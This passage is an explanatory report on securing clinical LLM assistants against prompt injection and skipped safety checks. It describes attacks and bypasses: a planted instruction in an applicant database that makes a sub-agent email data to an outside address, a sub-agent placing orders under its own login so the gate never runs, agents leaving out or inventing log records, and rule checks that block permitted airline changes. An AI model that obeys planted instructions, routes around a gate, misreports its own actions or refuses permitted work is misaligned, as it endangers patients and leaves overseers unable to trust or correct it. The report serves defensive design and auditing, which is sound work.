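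Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also raise a document's trust level after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, though they warn against relying too much on such detectors. Raising trust this way would be a mistake in a clinic, because a detector would pass "anticoagulant stopped" even if it were false.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that human checks can fail because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If a clinic asks staff to confirm every line of every letter, they will soon click "confirm" without reading. The clinic should ask them to confirm only facts that would loosen a safety rule.

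### A false laboratory value

Suppose the laboratory mixes up two samples and reports the patient's eGFR as 64 instead of 24. The number comes from the clinic's own laboratory, in the right field and with today's date, so every label is correct. The program takes the branch for adequate kidney function, the gate finds no rule against ibuprofen, and the order goes through.

No design based on provenance can prevent harmful content in permitted fields, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. Fan and colleagues exclude such content from their guarantee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that emails the day's calendar to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry cannot make the agent send a second email, but it can change the email's contents.

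Zheng and colleagues treat wrong record values as a separate problem that needs checks on the data. The clinic could hold an order when a new eGFR differs sharply from the last one. If her last result was 41, a jump to 64 would trigger this check, but a wrong value of 38 would not, and the system would still permit the ibuprofen.

Labels can also be lost before the assistant sees the data. If a doctor pastes "anticoagulant stopped" from the letter into her own note, the record shows her as the author, and the sentence is then trusted as much as the clinic's own data. Zheng and colleagues want a claim to keep its origin when a model condenses several records, so that an auditor can trace it back to each one. The auditor can't do this for text that a person has copied and pasted unless the EHR records the copying.

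Despite these gaps, the labels are useful because they reduce the number of sources that can cause a wrong order. Anyone can send the clinic a letter, but a laboratory result will be wrong only if someone with access to the laboratory's systems corrupts it or the laboratory makes a mistake. The clinic can concentrate its data checks on the sources that remain.

### Passing work to a sub-agent

Protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect a team of agents. Suppose the clinic's main assistant summarises the letter without letting its planning model read it, then asks an ordering sub-agent to "arrange what this summary recommends", with the summary pasted into the request. The sub-agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the letter's words as trusted instructions.

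Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2, that were meant to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database made the last agent also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents' programs did not change, so someone who inspected only those would have seen nothing wrong.

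A system can give each sub-agent one input for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result, and data keeps its labels when it is passed to a sub-agent. In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the two inputs. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering.

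GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks are too weak to show how much protection the newest models need. The way the two inputs work is a better argument for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, if agents can pass results freely in their requests, then for any team with even one untrusted tool, some request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

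### Two medical designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that separate reading from acting, ranging from an assistant that can only pick from a fixed list of actions to programs like CaMeL's. Two of their ten case studies are medical. Both concern a patient who tries to manipulate the tool, and both assume that the medical sources are trustworthy.

The first is a chatbot that answers questions about a drug from its leaflet. In the safer design, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the tool displays them unchanged, so it cannot show invented advice. But a user could still steer the search away from the contraindications, and the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen would then not see the passage she needs. Ordinary code could prevent this by always displaying the leaflet's section on interactions.

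The other chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a database or a doctor and explains the answer to the patient. To stop the patient's words from distorting the doctor's reply, the system deletes the patient's message before the model writes the explanation. A stricter version also deletes the model's summary of the symptoms, but then the explanation cannot respond to anything the patient said. The model can instead record the symptoms in a form with no free text, which cannot carry an injected instruction, but then the doctor won't learn about a symptom the form has no box for, such as black stools.

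These are designs without measurements, and a clinic would have to test how much useful information each one loses.

### Permitted reads that reveal too much together

Information-flow control limits both what untrusted data may influence and where private data may go. With private data, a combination of reads can cause harm even when the policy permits each read on its own.

Suppose a researcher is allowed to see a list of test results without names and the clinic's appointment calendar. If the assistant matches the two by date and time, she learns whose results they are. The reader labels don't stop this, because she is a permitted reader of both sources and therefore of their combination. The clinic needs a separate rule that forbids joining these two sources.

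Zheng and colleagues propose working out everything a plan would access before any data moves, and rejecting the plan if the combination exceeds what an institution permits. This approach would work well with a program like CaMeL's, because code can inspect every step in advance. An assistant that chooses one step at a time would need a record of what it has already read.

Actions can reveal private data too. If the assistant books a kidney specialist only for patients with a low eGFR, anyone who sees the booking can guess that the patient's eGFR is low. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, because a rule strict enough to prevent it would block most useful work.

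The researcher can also split her request. If she asks for the results on Monday and the calendar on Tuesday, each plan is harmless when checked alone. The system therefore has to keep a record of what each person has read across sessions. Even then, it cannot stop her from comparing Tuesday's calendar with a printout of Monday's results.

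## How is clinical policy turned into rules a machine can check?

Doctors write clinical guidelines for other doctors, who can fill the gaps from experience. A policy gate needs the same advice written as a test on data, so someone has to decide exactly what each phrase means.

### From a guideline sentence to codes

Suppose the clinic's guideline says: "Avoid NSAIDs in patients on anticoagulants, particularly where kidney function is severely reduced, unless a specialist advises otherwise."

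The clinic first has to decide whether the sentence is precise enough to encode. Zheng and colleagues would encode only the nearly deterministic parts of a guideline, such as contraindications and the fixed steps of sepsis care, and leave the rest, which can be large, to clinicians. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine the flowcharts for five cancer pathways in Britain's National Health Service, and 79% of the problems the models reported were ambiguities. One box contained the phrase "high risk of lung cancer" without a threshold.

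The clinic's sentence is clearer than that, but turning it into a rule still takes several decisions. "Severely reduced" kidney function becomes an eGFR below 30, and "a specialist advises otherwise" becomes a signed override. The clinic narrows "anticoagulants" to warfarin, which leaves patients on apixaban unprotected. "NSAIDs" includes aspirin, which some patients with mechanical heart valves take in low doses with warfarin on a cardiologist's advice. A pharmacist has to decide whether the rule covers these patients.

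The next step is to replace the policy's words with standard codes. SNOMED CT has codes for conditions, LOINC for laboratory tests and other measurements, and RxNorm for drugs. One word usually needs a list of codes. For example, LOINC has separate codes for eGFR values that laboratories calculate with different formulas, and a rule that lists only one of these codes will miss results recorded under the others.

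### The warfarin rule in pseudocode

The author of the rule also has to state which data it needs, which exceptions it allows and how old a test result may be. The finished rule might look like this:

```
RULE nsaid-warfarin-kidney, version 3, in force from 1 March

ingredients = active ingredients of the proposed order
medicines   = everything the patient currently takes
egfr        = her latest eGFR result, with its date

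IF ingredients are unknown             -> ESCALATE "unknown drug"
IF ingredients include no NSAID        -> PERMIT
IF medicines are unavailable           -> ESCALATE "no medication list"
IF medicines do not include warfarin   -> PERMIT
IF egfr is missing or over 90 days old -> ESCALATE "needs recent eGFR"
IF egfr < 30 and no valid override     -> BLOCK
OTHERWISE                              -> PERMIT
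```

"PERMIT" means only that this rule doesn't block the order; another rule still may. The 90-day limit is a compromise, because a shorter one would send more patients for blood tests and a longer one would let the gate accept a kidney result from before the patient got worse.

A developer could easily make two small mistakes in this rule. The first is to build the NSAID list from a broader category, "painkillers other than opioids". The list then includes paracetamol, so the gate blocks the safest ordinary choice for the patient's knee, and the nurse will soon notice.

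The second mistake is in the line that defines "medicines". FHIR has one record type for prescriptions and another for medicines patients report taking. If the developer searches only the clinic's own prescriptions, the rule misses warfarin that a hospital prescribed and the clinic recorded as a reported medicine. The gate then permits the ibuprofen without anyone noticing.

Testing the rule on past cases can reveal both mistakes. The clinic runs it on last year's orders, and a pharmacist reviews the orders on which the rule and the doctors disagreed, along with a sample of those both accepted. The doctors' past decisions can't be treated as the correct answers, since the doctors may have missed the warfarin too. Zheng and colleagues want such tests to measure both how often the rule refuses a good order and how often it permits a bad one.

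Past cases may include few or no orders that combine an NSAID, warfarin and an eGFR below 30, so the clinic also needs invented cases. These could include eGFRs of 29 and 30, a 91-day-old result, and warfarin listed only as a reported medicine.

### Clinical Quality Language and FHIR

Software can't run pseudocode, so the clinic could write the rule in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a language for clinical logic from HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR. A translator converts CQL into a form called ELM, which software can run on FHIR records. The Clinical Reasoning part of the FHIR standard covers how to package and share such rules. A related standard, CDS Hooks, lets the EHR call a rule service at set moments, such as when a doctor opens a patient's chart, and show the result as a card on the screen.

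With these standards, a clinic doesn't have to invent its own format, and another hospital can inspect or reuse the rule. The rule's author still has to decide exactly what it should do. In CQL, for example, comparing a missing eGFR with 30 gives "null", meaning unknown, and the author has to specify how the gate handles that result. The warfarin rule would also translate without an error despite its two mistakes.

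### Six classes of constraint

The warfarin rule is only one kind of rule a medical tool must follow. Zheng and colleagues sort the rules of clinical practice into six classes.

| Class | What the rules cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline contraindications and indications | Treatments that a guideline forbids or requires | No cetuximab for metastatic colorectal cancer with an activating KRAS mutation |
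| Coding integrity | The match between clinical terms and standard codes | A measurement must not have the code of a condition |
| Provenance and audit | The source of each claim | A doctor can trace a recommendation to a record and a guideline section |
| Patient-specific history | The proposed treatment and the patient's record over time | No drug with a major interaction for a patient on warfarin |
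| Governance | Access to data and sharing between institutions | Legal limits on matching similar patients across hospitals |
| Uncertainty and judgement | Decisions on which clinicians may reasonably differ | Treatment outside the guideline when no standard option remains |

The main example is cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR, a receptor that tells cancer cells to grow. An activating KRAS mutation keeps the growth signal on at a later step, so blocking the receptor doesn't help. The example also shows why rules need codes, since a text search that ignores capitals would confuse EGFR with eGFR, a measure of kidney function.

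Zheng and colleagues propose a runtime, the software in which the tool runs, that compiles each request into a plan with built-in checks. The runtime has four layers. The specification layer holds the rules, the planner turns the request into steps and checks, the execution layer runs them, and the audit layer stores the evidence.

Suppose a doctor asks which drugs could treat a patient with colorectal cancer. The plan fetches her genetic results and medication list, and a language model drafts possible treatments. If the draft includes cetuximab and the results show the KRAS mutation, a rule forbidding that combination makes the runtime replace the recommendation with a warning and log the event. The planner may reorder or skip minor checks to save time, but it may not reorder or skip a check for a contraindication.

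This is a vision paper without a working system. Zheng and colleagues expect most checks to be lookups that take little computation, which is plausible for cetuximab and warfarin, but they have not measured speed, missed violations or wrongly blocked treatments. They also leave open how expressive the rules can be before checking them takes too long for a clinical decision.

### Hard rules, soft norms and alert fatigue

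A clinician may override a soft norm, but not a hard rule, by giving a signed reason. Zheng and colleagues count any other departure from the policy as a failure of the system. They add that the same check may need to be compulsory in intensive care but advisory at an outpatient visit.

Hospitals have long experience with soft norms, because prescribing software has shown warnings about drug interactions for decades. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, puts the override rate at 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, estimates 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

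Zheng and colleagues attribute the 90% override rate to untailored alerts, which appear for any listed pair of drugs regardless of the patient's situation. But the meta-analysis reports high override rates even after hospitals had adjusted their systems to show far fewer alerts, which suggests that untailored alerts are not the full explanation.

Many overrides are correct because the alert was wrong. At one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of the alerts were for two kinds of anticoagulant together. Some false alarms came from encoding errors much like the paracetamol mistake. In some cases, the software looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so a patient who had merely switched from one kind to the other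 may well have triggered an alert. In others, the rule ignored patient data such as the QTc interval, a measurement from a heart tracing.

Other overrides are dangerous, though estimates of how many vary widely. In the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews, experts judged between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts to be appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts, and prescribers there accepted 40% of the remaining ones. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

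The best evidence for tailoring alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, The Lancet, 2024). The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the number of these combinations per 1,000 drug administrations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5–18%).

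In this trial, Bakker and colleagues tailored the alerts to intensive care by choosing which drug pairs mattered there. They did not tailor them to each patient's history, although Zheng and colleagues cite the trial as evidence for doing so. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts at all.

The trial's main outcome was risky drug combinations, not injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the reduction in harmful interactions was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56–1.34). The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm. Doctors can usually dismiss these alerts, so the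 result is weak evidence about a gate that blocks the order.

### A bypass that everyone can see

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make clinicians override alerts by habit, including the alerts that matter. A rule that doctors override by habit protects patients no better than having no rule. The alert still appears and the log records the doctor's name and reason, so the override isn't silent, but the log helps only if somebody reads it.

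The reasons recorded for overrides are often uninformative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, at 33%, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". If a clinic's policy permits overrides, Zheng and colleagues require only a reason and a signature, and a doctor can supply both by picking that phrase from a menu.

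A medical LLM tool could make the habit of overriding alerts worse. If the tool drafts more orders per hour, doctors will see more alerts, and if it also drafts the reason for an override, they only have to click "sign". The clinic should require doctors to write the reason themselves, at least for rules that prevent serious harm.

If a doctor overrides the warfarin rule with "will monitor" and nobody orders a blood test within a week, the software can detect this and refer the case to a pharmacist. Pharmacists can also review a sample of the remaining overrides. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations even though they had already dismissed the alert.

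The clinic should also track how often doctors override each rule. If they override a rule 95% of the time and the pharmacists agree with them, the rule is wrong or too broad, and the clinic should narrow or remove it. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, based on interviews with clinicians, also recommends removing ineffective alerts. It adds that junior doctors are likely to suffer more from alert fatigue than senior ones, so a clinic that consults only its senior doctors may underestimate the problem.

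### Can language models draft the rules?

Writing rules by hand takes a lot of expert time. Abioye and colleagues cite CAREPATH, a European project in which specialists had to write 296 rules. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to write the first drafts.

In *ShieldAgent* (2025), GPT-4o extracts individual policies from long documents and records each one's definitions, scope and source passage. It then converts the policies into temporal logic, a notation that can express, for example, that one event must come before another. A reviewer can compare each rule with its recorded source passage.

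*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such drafts are in medicine. Claude Opus 4.5 converted the diagnosis and staging sections of British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 rules. It listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared every rule with the original sentence and a plain-English version of the code.

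Most rules were correct, and the model rarely invented content. Its most common mistake was leaving something out, such as the word "urgent". The review classed incomplete rules as still clinically effective, which seems generous when the missing word determines how soon a patient with suspected cancer gets a scan. The model also consistently failed to encode the instruction to offer a scan *before* draining the bile duct.

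Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions. About 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have made. Most errors came from the model misreading the patient's description, not from the rules. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because the worked examples in the prompt came from the pancreatic guideline and the 20 patients triggered only about 64% of its rules. The model's translations of the lung guideline were less accurate.

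The rules also treat any fact absent from the record as false, so a missing medication list would count as "no warfarin". Gupta and colleagues recognise this danger and say their system isn't ready for clinical use.

PathWISE has a similar weakness. Models drafted CQL from the five cancer flowcharts, and all 15 resulting libraries compiled. But only 49% of the flowchart boxes were judged fully computable in the best of three set-ups, and 6% in the worst. A language model made that judgment, so these figures are uncertain. Where the system could not compute a box, it inserted the value "false" so that the code would still compile.

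In a contraindication rule, that placeholder would mean the contraindication never applies. PathWISE reduces the risk by showing unresolved boxes to the clinician. It chose the right route for 18 of 25 invented patients and flagged the other seven for human review. A safer placeholder for a policy gate would be "escalate".

Coding a guideline as rules can work better than having a model interpret it for each patient. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rules, then audited, tested and reviewed the code before freezing it. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, reading the patient's record, the coded rules reached the expected conclusion in 96.3% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the model. These scores are for the reviewed rules, so they don't show how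 many mistakes were in the drafts.

On a lung cancer benchmark, the same small model with coded rules got the exact cancer stage right in only about 31% of cases. Even good rules can give the wrong stage when the facts from the record are wrong.

Tests in customer service show that rules drafted too strictly can keep an agent from completing permitted tasks. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports tests of ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into code checks for individual tools. On airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a change, ToolGuard raised single-attempt success from 86.5% to 96.9%, but on tasks that required a permitted change, it cut success from 43.3% to 21.2%. In the paper's own method, GPT-5.4 turned three companies' policies into flowcharts, which a second model used to guide the agent. The average share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts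 rose from 42% to 62%, mostly because of a large gain in telecom.

The checks may have been too strict, or the agent may have given up after a block. In either case, a clinic that tested its new rules only on forbidden orders would have seen an improvement without learning that the agent handled permitted orders worse.

### Who approves a drafted rule?

People reviewed the drafts in several of these studies, but not always independently. Lu and colleagues reviewed their own rules, and Kang and colleagues checked their own flowcharts. Few people can judge both the medicine and the code well, so in a clinic, a pharmacist or doctor who didn't prepare the draft should approve its medical meaning, and a developer should confirm that the code matches it.

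The clinical reviewer needs the original policy sentence, a plain-English version of the rule and the results of the test cases. Someone other than the model that drafted the rule should write at least some of those cases. If the model drafted a rule for "anticoagulants" that covers only warfarin, its tests will probably have the same gap.

Omissions are the hardest mistakes to notice, because a reviewer who checks the rules one by one sees only what the model wrote. The reviewer should therefore start from the guideline and record whether each sentence became a rule or the clinic decided to leave it to doctors. Any sentence with neither entry is a possible gap. Once a rule passes review, its approved version goes into the signed manifest with the rest of the release.

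### When the guideline changes

Clinical guidelines change at irregular intervals. According to Zheng and colleagues, the US cancer network NCCN revises some of its guidelines several times a year. Zheng and colleagues propose that each institution pin its rules to a stated version of a guideline, so that an update takes effect only when the institution adopts it.

Suppose the clinic decides on 1 September to forbid NSAIDs for everyone on warfarin, whatever their eGFR. In June, the gate had permitted ibuprofen for another patient on warfarin, whose eGFR was 41. She has a bleed in October, and an investigator asks whether the gate failed. The gate correctly applied the June rule, so the fault was in the clinic's policy. But if the clinic has kept only the September rule, it will look as though the gate should have blocked the order, and the investigator will search for a software fault that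 never existed. If the clinic had loosened the rule instead, an order that violated the June rule might now look acceptable.

To repeat the June decision, the investigator needs the rule, the code lists and the gate software as they were in June, and the patient's data as the gate received them. If the laboratory corrected the June result from 41 to 24 in July, today's record shows 24, and even the old rule would block the order. The clinic therefore has to store both the date of the blood test and the date each value entered the record.

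In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) take the same approach to AI advice for industrial plants. Each verdict applies to one proposed action and one version of the plant's rules, and anyone with the same versions can repeat the check. They point out that a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, because people made the judgements behind the rules.

On 1 September, the clinic should run the new rule on every active prescription and give a doctor the list of patients whose prescriptions no longer comply. If the patient with the eGFR of 41 is still taking ibuprofen, she will be on that list a month before the bleed. Zheng and colleagues suggest a database technique that recalculates only the results affected by a rule change, though how much work it would save is still unknown.

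When a rule changes, old overrides need review too. A doctor who signed an override in June accepted the risk described in the June guideline. If the clinic has since changed the rule because new evidence showed a higher risk of bleeding, the override should not apply until the doctor has considered that evidence.

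## How would anyone notice that a check had been skipped?

An investigator can repeat the gate's decision from June, but has no decision to repeat for the ibuprofen ordered for the patient on warfarin. The vendor's sub-agent placed that order using its own login, so the gate never ran.

A skipped check is hard to notice in ordinary logs because a check that never runs leaves no entry. Anyone who searches the logs of the gate and the FHIR server for errors or blocked orders will find nothing wrong. If the sub-agent takes over more of the ordering, the number of blocked orders may even fall, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

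A log entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data that came back. An entry that reads "medication order created" without naming the drug or the patient has the same problem.

The software that runs an agent usually writes the agent's log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework, and a second model from another vendor agreed. In 19 of 28 runs, the coding agent SWE-agent saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made. This happened without tampering, because SWE-agent had refused certain replies, such as those with several calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal.

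### A receipt for every decision

A clinic can detect a skipped check by requiring a decision receipt before it accepts an order. The receipt is a signed record of which action the gate checked, which version of the policy it checked the action against, and the result.

1. The gate evaluates the proposed order and writes a receipt. It lists the patient, drug, dose and duration, the policy version, the medication list and eGFR that the gate used, the decision and the time.
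2. The gate signs the receipt with a secret key that no other program holds.
3. If the decision is "permit", the gate sends the order and the receipt to the order system.
4. The order system verifies the signature, compares the receipt with the order field by field, and confirms that the receipt is recent and unused. It rejects any order that fails.
5. The order system stores the receipt with the order.
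6. Every night, a separate program compares all the orders with all the receipts.

The sub-agent's order now arrives without a receipt, so the order system rejects it and logs the rejection. Without the field-by-field comparison, a receipt for paracetamol could accompany an order for ibuprofen.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems of this kind, also requires each receipt to identify the user, the service account and the agent. The gate must issue receipts for denied and deferred actions as well as permitted ones, so that a clinic can tell whether the gate blocked an ibuprofen order or never received one.

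In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the receipt contains a fingerprint of the policy, which identifies the exact version an auditor needs to repeat the decision. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), one receipt can serve as a condition for the next action. A clinic could accept an overridden NSAID order only if it comes with the receipt for a follow-up blood test.

Many clinics buy their order system and can't change it. They can instead put a small program in front of the FHIR server to verify receipts, provided the network allows no other route to the server. If they can't do that either, the nightly comparison will still find the order, but the patient may already have taken the ibuprofen.

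### Comparing orders with receipts

The comparison has to run in both directions, because each kind of mismatch has a different cause.

| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| An order without a receipt | The order bypassed the gate, or the receipt got lost |
| A "permit" receipt without an order | The order got lost, and the patient may be without her drug |
| An order that differs from its receipt | Someone changed the order after the check |

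The two records also need different authors, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose the assistant's own log lists two orders, both with approvals. The log would look the same if the assistant had placed a third, unapproved order and left it out, so nobody can tell from the log whether that happened. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only the entries the assistant wrote. The FHIR server's list of orders settles the question, because the assistant doesn't write it.

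The claim that the gate checks every order is therefore easier to disprove than to confirm. If the receipt log is complete, a single genuine order without a receipt disproves it. Confirming it requires an independent record of every order.

Zhao adds a third verdict, "undecidable", and illustrates it with an invented case about an agent that sends emails. One email has no approval on file, but a storage migration destroyed the approval log for that hour. It would be a mistake to call the email either a violation or compliant, and losing the log is also a failure. The mail server also lists four emails, while the agent's signed log lists only three. People share the agent's account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

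A clinic would have the same difficulty if the sub-agent used the nurse's login. Orders that staff place by hand have no receipts, so the comparison program has to know which orders came from software. Every software component should have its own login.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works. Their test environment kept its own record of the messages between each coding agent and its model, and a program compared that record with the agent's. Using rules the researchers had set before the runs, the program detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

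Readers who had only the agent's record did much worse. In a separate set of 115 pairs, the most cautious of three language models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. These were coding tasks, so the rates may differ in a clinic, but a nurse reading a tidy log would also have only the agent's record to judge by.

The comparison is reliable only if the receipt log is complete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, without raising an error. If a clinic's assistant placed 200 orders a day and the log lost 10% of the receipts, 20 properly checked orders would look like bypasses every night, and staff would soon stop investigating them. When a log entry is missing, the comparison program can instead verify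 the copy of the receipt stored with the order.

Searching the log can also hide gaps. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that someone who searches a log for all matching receipts can't tell whether the results are complete. The comparison program should therefore read the whole log rather than search it.

### Hash chains and later tampering

Someone who wants to hide an unchecked order could also edit the records afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function *H* computes a short fingerprint of a text, like the one in the signature on a guideline page. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the classic form:

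*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new log entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two before the program computes the next fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. If someone changes "ibuprofen" to "paracetamol" in entry 500, fingerprint 500 and all later ones no longer match.

An insider who controls the log can recompute every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards, and the new chain will look valid. To catch this, someone outside the clinic needs a fingerprint from entry 500 or later, copied before the change. The clinic could send its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log isn't tamper-evident unless someone audits it, even if its mathematics is sound.

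A chain check can miss entries removed from the end of a log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes an assistant that views a user's shared screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a log that is empty or missing its last entries. An auditor who holds the latest fingerprint and the number of entries would notice either problem.

Hash chains are slow to audit when the log is very large. To prove that one entry belongs to the chain, the logger has to supply every fingerprint between that entry and the latest one. In a log of 80 million events, this could take 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the fingerprints in a tree. The program hashes neighbouring fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains at the top. A proof then needs roughly one fingerprint from each of 27 layers, or about 3 KB. The tree also gives auditors a short proof that today's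 log extends yesterday's instead of replacing it.

A hospital network may need the tree, but a clinic with 100,000 receipts a year probably doesn't, because a year of fingerprints at 32 bytes each would take up about 3 MB.

Neither structure can reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues had a coding agent write false records to a hash chain in 28 runs. In half the runs, the agent left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified all 28 records as intact.

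### Proof from the hardware

If a vendor runs the output check on its own servers, the clinic can't see whether the check ran. A receipt signed by the vendor proves only that the vendor claims the check ran.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the check's code when the program loads. For each answer, it signs a statement containing that fingerprint and another of the question and answer. The clinic compares the first fingerprint with the check's published code and the second with the text it received. The vendor can keep its prompts and the rest of its agent secret.

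Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the check's code, a byte of the signed statement or the answer itself. Verification caught all 210 attempts, as the design implies it should.

The check and the answer each took 25–38% longer, and the signed statement added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but most hospitals could afford the price of $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month.

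Jin and colleagues say that this isn't proof of safety. One check they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. The check's code also has to be public, so a dishonest vendor can practise getting past it. The clinic has to trust the company that runs the hardware, and its software has to reject every answer without a valid statement.

### What a receipt cannot show

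A receipt shows that the gate applied a particular rule to particular data, but not that the rule or the data was correct. The VA's checks on the wrong drug numbers could all have produced valid receipts, and so could a check of an ibuprofen order that used the eGFR of 64 from a mixed-up sample.

Receipts make such mistakes easier to fix. When the laboratory corrects the result, the clinic can search for every receipt that contains the value 64 and review those orders the same day.

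Similarly, a receipt for an override can show that a doctor's account approved three days of ibuprofen, but it can't show what the doctor understood. Zhao notes this limit about approvals in general.

This system also doesn't cover advice unless the clinic extends it. The screen could be set to display only text that has a receipt from the output check. That still wouldn't reveal a missing emergency alert, because an alert that was never sent doesn't need a receipt.

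### Test requests through the live system

A clinic can look for skipped checks by sending its own test requests, or probes, through the system that staff use. Probes show whether a version that passed its tests before release still works after someone has changed a setting.

For example, the clinic invents a patient who takes warfarin and has an eGFR of 24. A program asks the assistant, in varied wording, for something for her sore knee, and sometimes asks for ibuprofen by name. The gate should block any NSAID order and issue a receipt for the refusal. As in the release tests, the clinic also needs a harmless order that should succeed, such as ibuprofen for a second invented patient with no contraindications.

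The invented patients have to take the same route as real ones. If the code recognises them and handles them separately, the probes test only that separate route. The safest place to stop a test order is therefore just before it would reach the pharmacy.

Suppose a fraction *f* of requests bypasses the check at random. Each probe has a chance of 1 − *f* of missing the problem, so *k* independent probes all miss it with probability

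(1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of requests bypass the check, 300 probes will all miss the problem about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The table shows how many probes the clinic needs for a 95% chance of detecting at least one bypass.

| Share of requests that bypass the check | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of detecting a bypass that affects a fraction *f* of requests, the clinic needs about 3 ÷ *f* probes. At ten probes a day, it would take about a month to detect a 1% bypass and most of a year to detect a 0.1% bypass.

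The formula fails when the bypass depends on a condition that the probes never meet. Suppose the fallback model has no gate, and the orchestration uses it only when the main model is overloaded on Monday mornings. If the clinic sends its probes at night, none of them will reach the fallback, so *f* is zero for these probes and even a million of them would miss a fault that affects 1% of real requests. Probes can also miss a bypass that occurs only when a record contains a scanned letter, if the invented patient's record has none.

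Developers should therefore create the unusual conditions instead of waiting for them. They can switch off the main model during a quiet period, attach a scanned letter, delete the eGFR or route the request through each sub-agent in turn. Ten such conditions, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two conditions. That is enough if a fault depends on only one or two of them.

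Nobody can list every condition in advance, so it also helps to compare orders with receipts. That comparison covers every real order, however rare its circumstances. Probes can find what the comparison misses, such as dangerous advice or a gate that runs but reads the wrong drug number.

### Can an LLM judge spot the fault?

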